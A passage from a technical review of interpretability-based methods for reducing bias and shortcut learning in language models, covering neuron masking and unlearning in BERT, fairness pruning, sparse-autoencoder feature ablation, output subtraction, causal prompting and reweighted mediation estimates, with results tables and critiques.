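This shortcut has no convenient minimal pairs, because no single replacement turns a pair of sentences with little overlap into one with a lot of overlap and leaves the rest alone. Sae Lim and colleagues therefore constructed the changed condition inside the model. They took 115 examples from the top 5% by word overlap, balanced across the possible answers, and averaged each neuron's activation over them. The result is a "biased" value for every neuron, which they patched into BERT while it processed ordinary examples:

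indirect effect of a neuron = average over examples of [ output with the neuron at its biased value / original output − 1 ]

The neurons with the largest effects were mostly in the last few layers. When Sae Lim and colleagues instead built the values from examples with very little overlap, the effects were smaller, which suggests that the biased values capture overlap. The biased values could still capture something else that high-overlap examples share, such as short second sentences.

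*Masking* multiplies the activation of each neuron by 0 or 1:

new activation = m × old activation, where m = 0 for the 700 neurons with the largest indirect effects and m = 1 for the others

There are 82,944 neurons in total, so this removes fewer than 1% of them. The remaining activations grow by about 0.9% to compensate.

Ranking neurons by indirect effect doesn't directly predict what masking them will do. The indirect effect measures what happens when a neuron moves to its biased value, while masking sets it to zero. Suppose a neuron is usually at 0.5 and its biased value is 0.2. Masking moves it past 0.2 to zero, which could strengthen the shortcut. Only testing the masked model can show whether the method works.

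*Gradient unlearning* changes weights instead of activations. Ordinary training computes the gradient of the loss, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the weights the opposite way. Unlearning moves them along the gradient:

new weights = old weights + α × gradient of the loss

The update, with step size α, applies only to the weights that directly compute the 700 selected neurons. Sae Lim and colleagues trained a simple model given little more than word overlap, and they apply the update only on examples that this model answers correctly and BERT answers wrongly. Raising BERT's loss on these examples pushes it further from the answers that the shortcut would give. Reversing the sign of the update would strengthen a bias, which they mention as a risk.

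The table shows accuracy on an ordinary inference test and on HANS, which McCoy and colleagues built to expose the shortcut. Guessing would give 50% on HANS.

| Version of BERT | Ordinary test | HANS |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 82.62% | 59.35% |
| Masking, neurons from mediation analysis | 80.87% | 64.05% |
| Masking, random neurons | 82.65% | 59.27% |
| Unlearning, neurons from mediation analysis | 81.68% | 62.35% |
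| Unlearning, random neurons | 82.40% | 59.86% |

This is better evidence for mediation analysis than the experiment on GPT-2. Masking 700 random neurons changed almost nothing, whereas masking the selected ones raised the HANS score by 4.7 points and lowered the ordinary test score by 1.75 points. Some drop on the ordinary test is expected, because the shortcut often gives the right answer there. A stricter comparison would use random neurons from the same late layers, since neurons there may have more influence on the answer regardless of what they respond to.

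The gain on HANS looks more modest when broken down, because part of it is a general shift towards answering "does not follow". In half of the examples, the second sentence does follow from the first. When the second sentence only rearranged words from the first, masking raised accuracy from 42.6% to 59.6% on examples where it did not follow, but lowered it from 95.0% to 85.5% on examples where it did.

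In other examples, the second sentence is an unbroken stretch of the first, as in "The lawyer near the actor laughed" and "The actor laughed". When the second sentence did not follow from the first, the masked model recognised this only 18.8% of the time, up from 7.6% before masking, so it still relied on the shortcut in most cases.

The number of neurons matters too:

| Neurons masked | Ordinary test | HANS |
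|---|---|---|
| 100 | 82.04% | 61.39% |
| 700 | 80.87% | 64.05% |
| 1,500 | 76.56% | 65.54% |
| 2,500 | 69.39% | 59.55% |
| 10,000 | 43.08% | 50.72% |

Sae Lim and colleagues chose 700 because it kept accuracy above 80% on a separate set of ordinary examples. Choosing the number that gave the best HANS score instead would have made the result look better than it was.

Sae Lim and colleagues used the same number of neurons for two other tasks. In paraphrase detection, where word overlap is also the shortcut, the score on a challenge set rose from 31.9 to 39.1 with masking and to 37.7 with unlearning. In fact-checking, where the shortcut is to judge a claim by its wording without reading the evidence, each method slightly lowered accuracy on both challenge sets. They suspect that examples of this shortcut are harder to identify, which would make the biased values less accurate.

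In their comparison, an existing technique called *debiasing masks*, which learns which weights to remove, was more effective on its own than mediation analysis. It reached 66.79% on HANS and 83.71% on the ordinary test, better than mediation-based masking on both. Adding gradient unlearning to it raised the HANS score to 70.05% but lowered the ordinary score to 82.23%. So the neurons found through mediation analysis still carried some of the shortcut after debiasing masks had reduced it.

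### Choosing neurons by how strongly they respond

Patching thousands of neurons one at a time is slow, and the analysis by Sae Lim and colleagues took up to 12 hours per model. A faster approach is to record how much each neuron's activation differs between the two halves of a minimal pair, without measuring whether the difference affects the output. *Fairness Pruning* (Martra, Martínez Cámara and Ureña López, July 2026) tried this on two Llama 3.2 models and on Salamandra-2B, a model with a strong focus on Spanish.

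Their English prompts form 70 pairs that cover age, gender, physical appearance, race and religion. In one pair, a Christian or a Muslim applies for a job, and the text breaks off after "The interviewer thought". Each neuron in the feedforward blocks gets a score:

BiasScore = average over pairs of | mean activation on one prompt − mean activation on the other |

Martra and colleagues then *pruned* between 1 and 40 of the highest-scoring neurons at a time by setting their weights to zero. They tested the pruned models on BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about people from different groups. The text contains the answer to the clear questions but not to the ambiguous ones, for which the model should reply that the answer is unknown. The bias score is positive if the model's errors lean towards the stereotype and negative if they lean away from it.

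These are the scores for religion in English after pruning the neurons that respond most to religion:

| Model | Neurons pruned | Ambiguous questions | Clear questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0 | 5.33% | 3.74% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1 | 5.00% | 4.76% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 5 | 3.67% | 4.63% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 40 | 6.67% | 6.62% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0 | 6.00% | 3.84% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 5 | 6.67% | 4.00% |
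| Llama 3.2 3B | 20 | 1.50% | −1.67% |

Pruning five neurons in the smaller model reduced bias on ambiguous questions but increased it on clear ones, and pruning 40 made both worse. In the larger model, pruning 20 neurons removed most of the bias on ambiguous questions and reversed it on clear ones. An engineer could not have predicted any of these effects from the BiasScore.

The generated text was just as unpredictable. Martra and colleagues pruned the five neurons that respond most to race in the smaller Llama model. In a story about a police officer approaching a Black man at night, the original model had the officer threaten to shoot the man, while the pruned model had the officer threaten to search him. But in a story about a Latino family moving house, the pruned model wrote that neighbours hated them for not being white, which the original model had not written.

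Martra and colleagues blame the absolute value in the formula, which discards the direction of the difference. The highest scores therefore go to a mixture of neurons that strengthen the stereotype and neurons that weaken it. They contrast this with earlier work on BERT by Voria and colleagues, who selected neurons by their contribution to the stereotyped answer. There, removing one to three neurons per stereotype consistently made that answer less likely.

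Keeping the sign of the activation difference, as Martra and colleagues propose, may not be enough, because a neuron can respond strongly to religion without influencing the output, just as a probe can find information that a model never uses. One neuron in the smaller Llama model had a score for religion 32% higher than any other neuron's, yet pruning it left five of nine generated texts unchanged. An indirect effect measures influence on the output, and its sign gives the direction of that influence. Da and colleagues discarded the sign by taking the absolute value.

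General abilities hardly changed after pruning. The smaller Llama model kept an average of 99.49% of its original performance across four pruning experiments and five tests. Martra and colleagues infer that separate circuits handle demographic attributes and general abilities. This conclusion seems too strong, because the largest experiment removed only 40 of 131,072 neurons, and a transformer can usually lose that many without visible effect. They did not prune random neurons for comparison, which also makes it hard to judge how unusual the changes in bias were.

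Another option is to search directly for a set of components to remove, without ranking them individually. *Attention Pruning* (2025) does this for attention heads. Testing every possible set would take too long, so the method trains smaller models to predict how removing a set of heads would affect bias and general performance, then searches for the best balance between the two. It reduced gender bias by up to 40%. Because the search evaluates whole sets, it can account for heads that matter only in combination. However, it doesn't show how the removed heads produce the bias.

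### Different data, different components

Chintam and colleagues identified attention heads mostly in the last layers of GPT-2 small, while Vig and colleagues had identified heads in the middle layers. Chintam and colleagues attribute this difference to the data, since they used the profession prompts, whereas Vig and colleagues searched for heads using the pronoun resolution sentences of Winobias and Winogender.

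The two studies also patched different things. Vig and colleagues replaced the attention weights, and Chintam and colleagues replaced each head's output at the last position in the prompt. The difference between the layers could come from the data, the procedure or both.

The position of the measurement probably matters in the other studies too. Vig and colleagues patched neurons at the profession word and found the largest effects in the first two layers. Da and colleagues and Sae Lim and colleagues patched neurons at the marker that the classifier reads and found the largest effects in the last layers. Information about gender or word overlap starts at the words themselves and has to reach the marker through attention, so neurons at the marker may carry little of it until late in the model. Large effects in the last layers could then mean only that the information has reached the marker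 by that point.

The language of the prompts also affects which neurons are found. Martra and colleagues compared the 1% of neurons that responded most to each attribute in English with the top 1% in Spanish. In the Llama models, the overlap was between 0.13 and 0.20, on a scale where 1 means identical sets. It was highest for religion and lowest for physical appearance. Pruning based on English prompts would therefore miss most of the neurons that respond most to the same attribute in Spanish.

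Even within English, how well a repair works may depend on the subject of the text. *Breaking Down Bias* (2025) reports that pruning neurons could bring average racial bias close to zero when the test had the same context as the examples used to choose them. But pruning neurons chosen using examples of financial decisions reduced bias in commercial transactions by only about 40%. The paper suggests that models represent racial bias partly in a separate form for each domain. If so, anyone deploying a model for a particular purpose would have to repeat the search with examples from that use.

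## Corrections made while the model runs

Retraining and pruning change a model for everyone who uses it. If the components behind a bias differ from one use to another, an engineer may want to correct the model for one use without changing it for the others. Corrections made while the model runs allow this because they don't alter its weights. An engineer can switch off learned features inside the model, subtract the estimated effect of a shortcut from its output, or reword the prompt.

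### The indirect effect of a feature

To find features that are easier to interpret than neurons, researchers train a *sparse autoencoder*, a separate network that rewrites an activation as a sum of features, only a few of which are active on any one text:

activation = f₁ × v₁ + f₂ × v₂ + … + constant + error

Each v is a fixed direction in activation space, and each f is the strength of that feature on the current text. The error is whatever the features don't reproduce. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained such autoencoders for Pythia-70M, a very small language model, and the error made up 1% to 15% of the variance. To ablate a feature, an experimenter sets its f to zero and leaves the rest of the sum unchanged, so any information about gender in the error term remains.

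The indirect effect of a feature on a single text is the change that ablation causes:

indirect effect = output with f set to 0 − output with f unchanged

The output here is one number, such as the log probability of the correct answer. An exact calculation takes a separate run for every feature, and the autoencoders in this experiment had 64 times as many features as the activation has numbers. Marks and colleagues therefore approximated the effect with a gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes as f changes slightly:

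indirect effect ≈ gradient of the output with respect to f × (new value of f − old value of f)

A single backward pass gives the gradients for all features. The approximation is exact if the output is a linear function of f, but it can be far off otherwise. Suppose the output is f² and f rises from 1 to 3. The true change in the output is 9 − 1 = 8. The gradient at f = 1 is 2 and f rises by 2, so the estimate is 2 × 2 = 4, half the true change.

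*Integrated gradients* reduce this error by averaging the gradient over several points between the old and new values. With ten evenly spaced points, the estimate in the example is 8.4. Marks and colleagues found that the simple version worked well for most features but underestimated effects in the earliest layers, so they used the averaged version.

### Removing gender from a profession classifier

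The test case was a classifier that reads a short biography and predicts whether the person is a professor or a nurse. All the professors in the training set were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could do equally well by learning either profession or gender. The test set had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

Most methods for removing a shortcut need some training examples on which the shortcut fails, and here there were none. The method that Marks and colleagues propose, *SHIFT* (Spurious Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming), relies on a person's judgement instead:

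1. Estimate the indirect effect of each feature on the classifier's accuracy and keep the features with large effects. This left 67.
2. Have a person examine the texts on which each feature is most active, and the words whose probability changes most when it is off. The person then decides whether the feature is relevant to the task.
3. Ablate the features that the person considers irrelevant. There were 55, including some that promote words associated with women in women's biographies.
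4. If necessary, retrain the classifier on the same biased training set while the features stay off.

The optional last step does change weights. In the second step, someone has to decide which pathways are unfair, and the method doesn't help with that decision.

The table shows results on the balanced test set. "Match with gender" is the classifier's accuracy when its answers are scored as guesses about gender, so 50% means it has stopped using gender. The last column gives the classifier's lowest accuracy across the four groups.

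| Version of the classifier | Correct profession | Match with gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features off, chosen by a person | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| The same, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 features off, chosen with balanced data | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 neurons replaced by averages, chosen with balanced data | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
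| Trained on balanced data from the start | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Selecting features by human judgement worked at least as well as selecting them automatically with the balanced data. Ablating neurons worked much worse, even when they were selected with that data, because the neurons that carry information about gender also help to identify the profession. Ablating the same number of random features left predictions matching gender 87.5% of the time, so the choice of features mattered.

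The retraining step mattered more on a larger model, Gemma-2-2B. Ablating 43 features reduced the match with gender from 81.9% to 51.5%, but the worst group's accuracy was still 50.0%. Retraining raised that accuracy to 92.9%. The ablated features had evidently also carried some useful information about professions.

*SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, a reply to the experiment, argues that the task was too easy. Ten of the 55 features belong to the word vectors that enter the first layer. Ablating only those ten gave 85.6% accuracy overall and 72.3% in the worst group, nearly as good as ablating all 55. Ablating only the other 45 gave 84% overall and 58.5% in the worst group.

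An even simpler remedy worked as well. Deleting pronouns and gendered titles from the biographies and training a new classifier, with no autoencoder at all, gave 93.7% accuracy and 89.2% in the worst group. (This classifier read an earlier layer of the model. At the layer that Marks and colleagues used, accuracy was 86.5%.)

According to the reply, the fault lies with the dataset and not the method, which seems fair. The original experiment is good evidence that a person can recognise the features behind a shortcut, but it doesn't show that features are needed when the shortcut is a few words that could be deleted from the text. A harder test would use a proxy such as writing style, which can't be removed by deleting a short list of words.

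### Stereotypes and recognition in Gemma-2-9B

Removing all gender information from the profession classifier did no harm because the task didn't require it, but a general-purpose model must be able to recognize that "my sister" refers to a woman. *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (Shan and Mueller, 2025) tested whether ablation could reduce stereotypes in the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-9B while preserving this kind of recognition.

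The prompts contain a list of eight words and ask the model to write a label after each. When the words are first names, the model has to choose a race or gender, and its answers can be compared with the labels in a set of 400 names to measure recognition. When the words are professions, no answer is correct, since the word "janitor" doesn't determine a person's race. The prompt requires a label anyway, so an unbiased model would have to use each label equally often.

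Shan and Mueller measured bias as the KL divergence between the model's labels for a profession and an even split, averaged over 41 professions, so zero means no skew. For another task, in which the model labelled the education level of people in each profession, they used US labour statistics as the reference instead. Their "education bias" is therefore mostly inaccuracy about professions rather than unequal treatment of a protected attribute.

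They selected features in two main ways. *Attribution* ranks features by their estimated indirect effect on the label, using integrated gradients. *Correlation* ranks them by how closely their activity follows the label, whether or not they influence it. For each ranking, they set the top 100 features per layer to zero at the last token of the word before the label. They also tried the features in both rankings, and the attribution features that weren't in the correlation ranking.

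| Features ablated | Recognition from names | Bias on professions | Change in bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender of names, attribution | 87.3% → 88.0% | 0.686 → 0.644 | −6.1% |
| Race of names, attribution | 94.9% → 92.9% | 0.910 → 0.599 | −34.2% |
| Race of names, correlation | 94.9% → 95.2% | 0.910 → 1.125 | +23.6% |
| Race of names, in both rankings | 94.9% → 95.1% | 0.910 → 1.784 | +96.0% |
| Race of professions, correlation | 94.9% → 81.1% | 0.910 → 1.011 | +11.1% |
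| Education, attribution | (not applicable) | 1.692 → 2.969 | +75.5% |
| Education, correlation | (not applicable) | 1.692 → 1.172 | −30.7% |

Attribution gives the best results for gender and race. Compared with its starting level, recognition rose by 0.8% for gender and fell by 2.1% for race.

The 6.1% reduction in the gender score could be the result of about three changed answers out of about 328, since each of the 41 professions appeared eight times. Nearly every profession had the same score before and after. The exceptions that Shan and Mueller list are cook, whose score fell by 0.59, and CEO and supervisor, whose scores each fell by 0.54. Averaged over all 41 professions, these three drops come to 0.041, almost all of the overall drop of 0.042. If a profession was always given one gender before the correction and is given the other in one of eight answers afterward, its score falls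 by 0.54 (with logarithms to base 2, which the published values imply).

The reduction in racial bias is spread across more occupations. Bias fell by 1.45 for sheriff, 1.27 for engineer, 1.09 for cashier and 0.99 for developer, but rose by 0.36 for janitor, 0.31 for sewer, 0.26 for carpenter and 0.16 for counselor. The corrected model might therefore write about manual workers in a more stereotyped way than the original, even though average bias fell by a third.

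Ablating the features chosen by attribution failed on education because the model defaulted to the most common answer. It had given teachers a bachelor's degree 75% of the time and a master's 25% of the time, but after the ablation it always answered "Bachelor". For counselors, the share of master's degrees fell from 75% to zero. Ablating the correlation features spread the answers out, which brought them closer to the labour statistics on average, but it made the answers for lawyers less accurate. American lawyers normally hold a doctoral-level law degree, which the original model always gave them and the corrected model gave them only 43% of the time.

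### Are they separate mechanisms?

Shan and Mueller conclude that stereotyping and recognition are "mechanistically independent". Their best evidence is the race result, where a third of the measured bias disappeared with little loss of recognition.

They also tested the ablation on Winogender, which has 240 sentences where the pronoun goes against the stereotype of the job. Accuracy on these rose from 69.6% to 79.6% with attribution features. Accuracy on the remaining sentences barely changed, as expected if the model relied less on the stereotype.

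But a mechanism shared by both tasks could produce the same results. The model usually infers gender or race correctly and by a wide margin from a typical first name, which is strong evidence. A profession is no evidence, so a slight preference in the model decides the label. Moderate damage to the shared mechanism could change the labels that depend on slight preferences without changing the confident answers. Ablating random features would help to rule this out, but none of the four sets of features was random. On Winogender, ablating any of the four sets raised accuracy on the counter-stereotypical sentences to between 78.3% and 79.6%, so the choice of set made little difference.

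The features behind the 34.2% reduction had the largest estimated effects on recognising race from names, yet removing them barely affected that recognition. Several of them respond to dates, numbers, program code or technical language. Shan and Mueller suggest that the model associates formal language with competence, and competence with certain groups. However, the prompts are bare lists in a rigid format, so the features may just help the model follow that format. Attribution ablations made the model's text less regular, raising perplexity by 30% on average, but by only 3.4% for the race features.

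The result depended on the format. When Shan and Mueller repeated the experiment with the label before the word, so that the model had to pick a name or profession to match a race, every ablation increased race bias and reduced accuracy on names. A self-contained stereotype mechanism should not depend this much on word order.

The features also do not seem specific to one attribute. Ablating the attribution features for education reduced gender bias by 9.7%, more than ablating those for gender did. The pattern reversed in the smaller Gemma-2-2B, where gender bias fell by about 24% and race bias by less than 4%.

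Shan and Mueller themselves describe race bias as "deeply entangled" with recognition, which is hard to reconcile with the two being independent. Their results support the narrower conclusion that, in one prompt format, some features influence stereotyped labels more than they influence recognition. That could still help an engineer who needs to correct a model for a fixed task and can test the correction on that task.

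### Subtracting a shortcut from the output

A correction can also adjust a model's answers without changing its internals. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlation in Natural Language Understanding with Counterfactual Inference*, Udomcharoenchaikit, Ponwitayarat and colleagues (2022) did this for word overlap and similar shortcuts, but they did not study social bias.

They trace the overlap shortcut to the people who wrote the training data. When asked for a sentence that follows from a given one, writers tend to reuse its words. In the causal diagram, this habit affects the prediction along two paths:

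writing habit → text → prediction

writing habit → prediction

The path through the text is legitimate, because the text has to determine the answer. The direct path is the shortcut. To estimate its strength, Udomcharoenchaikit and colleagues trained a simple statistical model that never sees the text. For natural language inference, it knows only what share of the words the two sentences have in common, and whether the second sentence is an unbroken stretch or a complete grammatical unit of the first. They then corrected the main model, BERT, with one of two formulas:

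mediation formula: corrected score = score from both models combined − score from the shortcut model combined with a constant

simple subtraction: corrected score = score from the main model − c × score from the shortcut model

The mediation formula computes a total indirect effect, keeping only the influence that passes through the text. The constant stands for a text without the writing habit. Simple subtraction measures how the answer changes when the main model replaces the shortcut model. In both cases, the final answer is the one with the highest corrected score.

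Take the sentences "The nurse near the singer walked" and "The singer walked". The second does not follow from the first, but all its words appear there in the same order. With invented scores and c = 0.5, simple subtraction gives:

| Answer | Main model | Shortcut model | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.55 − 0.40 = 0.15 |
| Contradicts | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.10 − 0.04 = 0.06 |
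| Neither | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.35 − 0.06 = 0.29 |

The answer changes from "follows" to "neither", which is correct. In another pair, "The singer walked to the theater" and "The singer walked", the second sentence does follow from the first, but the shortcut model gives the same scores as before. If the main model gives "follows" 0.70 and "neither" 0.25, the corrected scores with c = 0.5 are 0.30 and 0.19, and the answer is still right. With c = 1 they are −0.10 and 0.13, so the correction wrongly changes the answer to "neither". Udomcharoenchaikit and colleagues therefore tuned c on separate data.

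On HANS, the test for the overlap shortcut, BERT's accuracy rose from 65.6% to 66.7% with the mediation formula and to 68.1% with simple subtraction. Accuracy on the ordinary test stayed at 84.8%. Sae Lim and colleagues later masked neurons, which improved accuracy more on HANS but lowered it on the ordinary test. Subtraction also works on models trained by someone else. It raised the HANS score of a downloaded copy of RoBERTa-large, a stronger relative of BERT, from 73.1% to 75.1%.

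Subtraction produced larger gains, but also larger losses, when added to a model that another method had already partly corrected. Combined with a method that makes the model less confident on examples the shortcut can solve, subtraction raised the score on a paraphrase challenge set from 32.7 to 58.5. On fact-checking, the same combination lowered ordinary accuracy from 86.4% to 80.7%, or to 67.4% without the tuned value of c.

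The method is also limited because the shortcut model gives identical scores to pairs with the same overlap, so they all get the same correction. This makes "follows" a less likely answer for all of them, which helps only if the main model was already less sure of that answer where it was wrong, and often it wasn't. For example, "The artist believed the scientists" does not follow from "The artist believed the scientists slept", but even a version of BERT with both subtraction and another correction recognised this kind of case only 1.2% of the time.

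This method uses the formulas of mediation analysis but does not measure anything inside BERT. It subtracts the strength of the shortcut in a separate model, and BERT may rely on the shortcut more or less than that model does.

### Prompts based on a causal diagram

Feature ablation requires access to a model's activations, and subtraction requires its scores. Users of a commercial model may have neither. *Prompting Fairness* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses a causal diagram to design prompts. In one example, a driver offers a teacher a ride, "but she had an accident on the way". A model that links "she" to teachers will take "she" to mean the teacher, although the driver is more likely to have the accident.

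In simplified form, the diagram has two paths to the decision:

gender → text that mentions gender → decision

people and situation → facts that don't mention gender → decision

Gender should not influence the lower path, but it can do so through the training data. Li and colleagues attribute this to *selection*, which can make unrelated things correlate in a sample because of what gets included. For example, two diseases that are unrelated in the population can correlate among hospital patients, because people with neither disease are less likely to be in hospital. Similarly, a collection of text may contain too many female secretaries and male chief executives, which makes those jobs correlate with gender.

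They propose three kinds of prompt:

- *Encourage the use of facts.* Replace "she" with each person in turn and ask which version is more likely in real life. Then include the model's answer when asking the original question.
- *Counteract the training data.* Tell the model to assume that men and women are equally common among drivers and among teachers.
- *Discourage the use of social cues.* Tell the model not to use gender information.

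Li and colleagues present a theorem that the decision will be independent of gender if all three prompts fully achieve their aims. This offers limited reassurance because it assumes that the prompts work. The proof also has a gap, because it shows only that each of the two direct influences on the decision is independent of gender, and the two together may not be. Suppose a coin toss determines one influence, and the other matches it for men and is the opposite for women. Comparing the two would then reveal a person's gender, although neither would alone.

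Li and colleagues never combined all three prompts in their experiments. For WinoBias, they used the prompts about facts and equal representation. The table shows accuracy before and after adding these prompts on the harder sentences, which require world knowledge. The gap is the difference in accuracy between sentences that fit the stereotype and those that go against it.

| Model | Against the stereotype | Fits the stereotype | Gap in points |
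|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 43.0% → 73.3% | 79.2% → 74.0% | 36.2 → 0.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 63.0% → 72.7% | 94.0% → 84.7% | 31.1 → 11.9 |
| Claude 2 | 67.6% → 74.1% | 92.1% → 75.2% | 24.6 → 1.1 |
| GPT-4 | 82.5% → 94.6% | 98.0% → 96.7% | 15.5 → 2.2 |

The gap shrank in every model, and in GPT-4 it shrank more than with two existing techniques. Asking GPT-4 to think step by step left a gap of 11.3 points, and showing it 16 worked examples left 9.2. How the gaps shrank matters more than their sizes, because these models are now several generations old.

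In GPT-4, nearly all of the change came from better answers on the counter-stereotypical sentences. In Claude 2, most of it came from worse answers on the stereotypical ones, and its average accuracy fell by about five points. Some loss is expected when a model stops using a shortcut, as with word overlap. But Claude 2 also lost about 12 points on the easier sentences, where grammar alone determines who the pronoun refers to, so the prompts also seem to have made it worse at resolving pronouns.

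Li and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on the clear questions in BBQ. They replaced the people with "Person X" and "Person Y" to get the facts, then told the model not to use the social category. Accuracy rose from 74.2% to 97.7% on questions about religion and from 68.4% to 97.6% on questions about socioeconomic status. The researchers left out the ambiguous questions, so it is unknown whether the prompts would stop the model from guessing by stereotype when the text doesn't contain the answer.

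A breakdown of GPT-4's errors on Winobias helps explain why the prompts work. Without them, GPT-4 answered the gender-free question correctly but the original one wrongly for 26.9% of the counter-stereotypical sentences. Telling it to assume equal representation only reduced this to 25.8%. Giving it its own answer to the gender-free question reduced it to 5.3%, and doing both reduced it to 1.8%. Most of the improvement therefore came from including the gender-free answer in the prompt, which is usually also the correct answer to the original question.

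This makes it difficult to know how the prompt affected the pathway from gender to the decision. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a prompt cannot set the model's internal representations to chosen values, and that nobody outside the company can observe them. The diagram is a hypothesis about those representations, and the experiments compare only questions and answers. The prompt may have weakened the influence of "she", or that influence may be as strong as before but outweighed by the fact in the prompt. If it is only outweighed, the bias could return whenever the facts are less clear.

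To distinguish the two, an experimenter could replace the activation at "she" with the one at "he", with and without the added prompt, and check whether the prompt reduces the indirect effect. That would require open weights, and all four models in the Winobias experiment are closed.

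## Statistical adjustment when the causes cannot be set by experiment

Minimal pairs and patched activations let a researcher change one thing and keep everything else the same. Prompts that people wrote for their own purposes differ in topic, length and tone all at once, so a component that is active whenever the reply is harmful may only be responding to the topic. Researchers who use such prompts have to correct for these differences statistically, as epidemiologists do for differences between patients.

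### How topic can mislead

In an invented example, a model receives 1,000 prompts, half about politics and half about cooking. It gives toxic replies to 20% of the political prompts and 2% of the cooking prompts. One neuron responds to political vocabulary but has no influence on the reply. Its activation is high on 90% of the political prompts and 10% of the cooking prompts.

| Neuron | Topic | Prompts | Toxic replies | Rate |
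|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fires | Politics | 450 | 90 | 20% |
| Fires | Cooking | 50 | 1 | 2% |
| Silent | Politics | 50 | 10 | 20% |
| Silent | Cooking | 450 | 9 | 2% |

Within each topic, the rate of toxic replies is the same whether or not the neuron fires. Over both topics together, 18.2% of replies are toxic when it fires and 3.8% when it does not, so someone who saw only these combined rates would suspect that the neuron contributes to toxicity.

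One remedy is to weight the prompts so that both topics are equally common in the two conditions. Each prompt's weight is the overall share of prompts on which the neuron is in that state, divided by the share within the prompt's own topic. A political prompt on which the neuron fires gets 0.5 / 0.9 = 0.56, and a cooking prompt on which it fires gets 0.5 / 0.1 = 5. Each row of the table then counts as 250 prompts, and the toxicity rate is 11% whether or not the neuron fires. The drawback is that rare cases get large weights. One more toxic reply among the 50 cooking prompts on which the neuron fires would raise the weighted rate by one percentage point.

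### An indirect effect without patching

Fotouhi and colleagues used weights of this kind to estimate indirect effects. Their causal diagram has these paths:

topic → prompt → activation of a component → harmfulness of the reply

prompt → harmfulness of the reply

topic → harmfulness of the reply

They want to know how harmful the reply to a prompt q would be if the component had the activation that belongs to another prompt, q′. Activation patching answers this with an extra run. Fotouhi and colleagues instead reweight the replies they already have. With n for the activation, x for the topic and f for how common something is, Bayes' rule turns their weight into

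weight = [f(n | q′, x) / f(n | q, x)] × [f(q) / f(q | x)]

The first factor gives more weight to replies produced while the component was in a state typical of q′. The second corrects for topic, much as in the example above.

Suppose the prompts are either polite or rude and all share one topic, so the second factor is 1. A neuron fires on 20% of polite prompts and 60% of rude ones. Polite prompts get toxic replies 10% of the time when it fires and 5% of the time when it doesn't, or 6% overall. To estimate what would happen on polite prompts if the neuron fired as often as it does on rude ones, we weight the polite prompts on which it fires by 60 / 20 = 3 and the others by 40 / 80 = 0.5. The weighted rate of toxic replies is 8%, up from 6%, so the indirect effect is 2 percentage points.

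Real prompts don't come in two kinds. Fotouhi and colleagues represent each one as a vector of 768 numbers, and estimating how common such a vector is within a topic is very difficult. A small error in a denominator can produce an enormous weight. *Entropy balancing* therefore skips the estimation and looks directly for a set of weights with these properties:

- No weight is negative, and together they add up to 1.
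- After weighting, the prompt vectors no longer correlate with the topic. (A second set of weights does the same for topic and activation together.)
- Among all the sets that satisfy this, the chosen one is the most even, which means that it has the lowest sum of w × log w.

In the example about politics and cooking, entropy balancing of neuron and topic gives weights in the same proportions as before. Fotouhi and colleagues also add a penalty that makes the weights more even but leaves a little correlation. As the penalty gets stronger, the weights get closer to equal, and equal weights make no adjustment.

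The method estimates the average indirect effect by comparing each prompt that received a toxic reply with 200 others picked at random, and it caps the highest and lowest 5% of values. It takes one run per prompt, whereas patching needs further runs for every component.

The weights are valid only if any activation could occur with any prompt. Mediation analysis in people relies on a similar assumption, which is often plausible there. But a network computes its activations from the prompt, so the exact activation for q would almost never occur with q′, and the first factor of the weight would be zero. Fotouhi and colleagues acknowledge the problem and compress the prompt vectors and the activations to 25 numbers each, which makes different prompts look more alike. The compression makes the weights computable by discarding detail, some of which may matter for toxicity.

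### Toxicity in two small models

In the experiment, Bloomz (1.7 billion parameters) and Phi-3-mini completed prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a dataset for testing whether models produce toxic text. GPT-4 labelled 7.5% of Bloomz's completions and 5.2% of Phi-3-mini's as toxic. An algorithm sorted the prompts into three clusters, which served as the topics. Fotouhi and colleagues then estimated the average indirect effect of each feedforward block, with and without adjusting for topic.

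Adjusting for topic made the effects more even across blocks, especially in Bloomz. Fotouhi and colleagues conclude that more blocks contribute to toxicity than appear to without adjustment. If they are right, disabling only the few highest-ranked blocks would remove less toxicity than an engineer might hope. They did not test this, and they leave masking the components to future work.

The clusters may be too coarse for topic to explain the change. Toxicity rates in the three clusters were 8.7%, 6.6% and 7.5% for Bloomz, and 5.9%, 4.8% and 5.0% for Phi-3-mini. A component with no influence that was active on every prompt in the most toxic cluster and on none in the least toxic one would show a false gap of only 2.1 points in Bloomz and 1.1 in Phi-3-mini. The invented neuron had a false gap of 14.4 points because toxicity rates differed so much between politics and cooking. Weighting can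 also change estimates for reasons unrelated to confounding, such as a few prompts having large weights.

The comparison doesn't establish that earlier patching studies were wrong either. Fotouhi and colleagues present their method as a correction to activation patching, but their baseline is their own estimator with the topic left out. Patching holds the prompt fixed, and therefore the topic, which rules out this confounding. Their warning applies to studies that infer a component's role from observed activations and replies without intervening. They expect topic to confound gender bias in the same way, but they measured only toxicity.

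The arrow from topic to reply is also odd. A model receives only the prompt, so a topic can affect the reply only through the prompt's words. The arrow makes sense if it represents information that isn't in the prompt vector. But the three clusters are computed from those same vectors, so they can't add information that the full vectors lack.

Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, study this loss of information in a related setting, where a researcher reweights one collection of texts to predict how a model will perform on another. Some variables, such as who wrote or labelled a text, are not in the text at all. Others are there for a human reader but disappear when a model turns the text into a vector. Their bound on the resulting error is a product:

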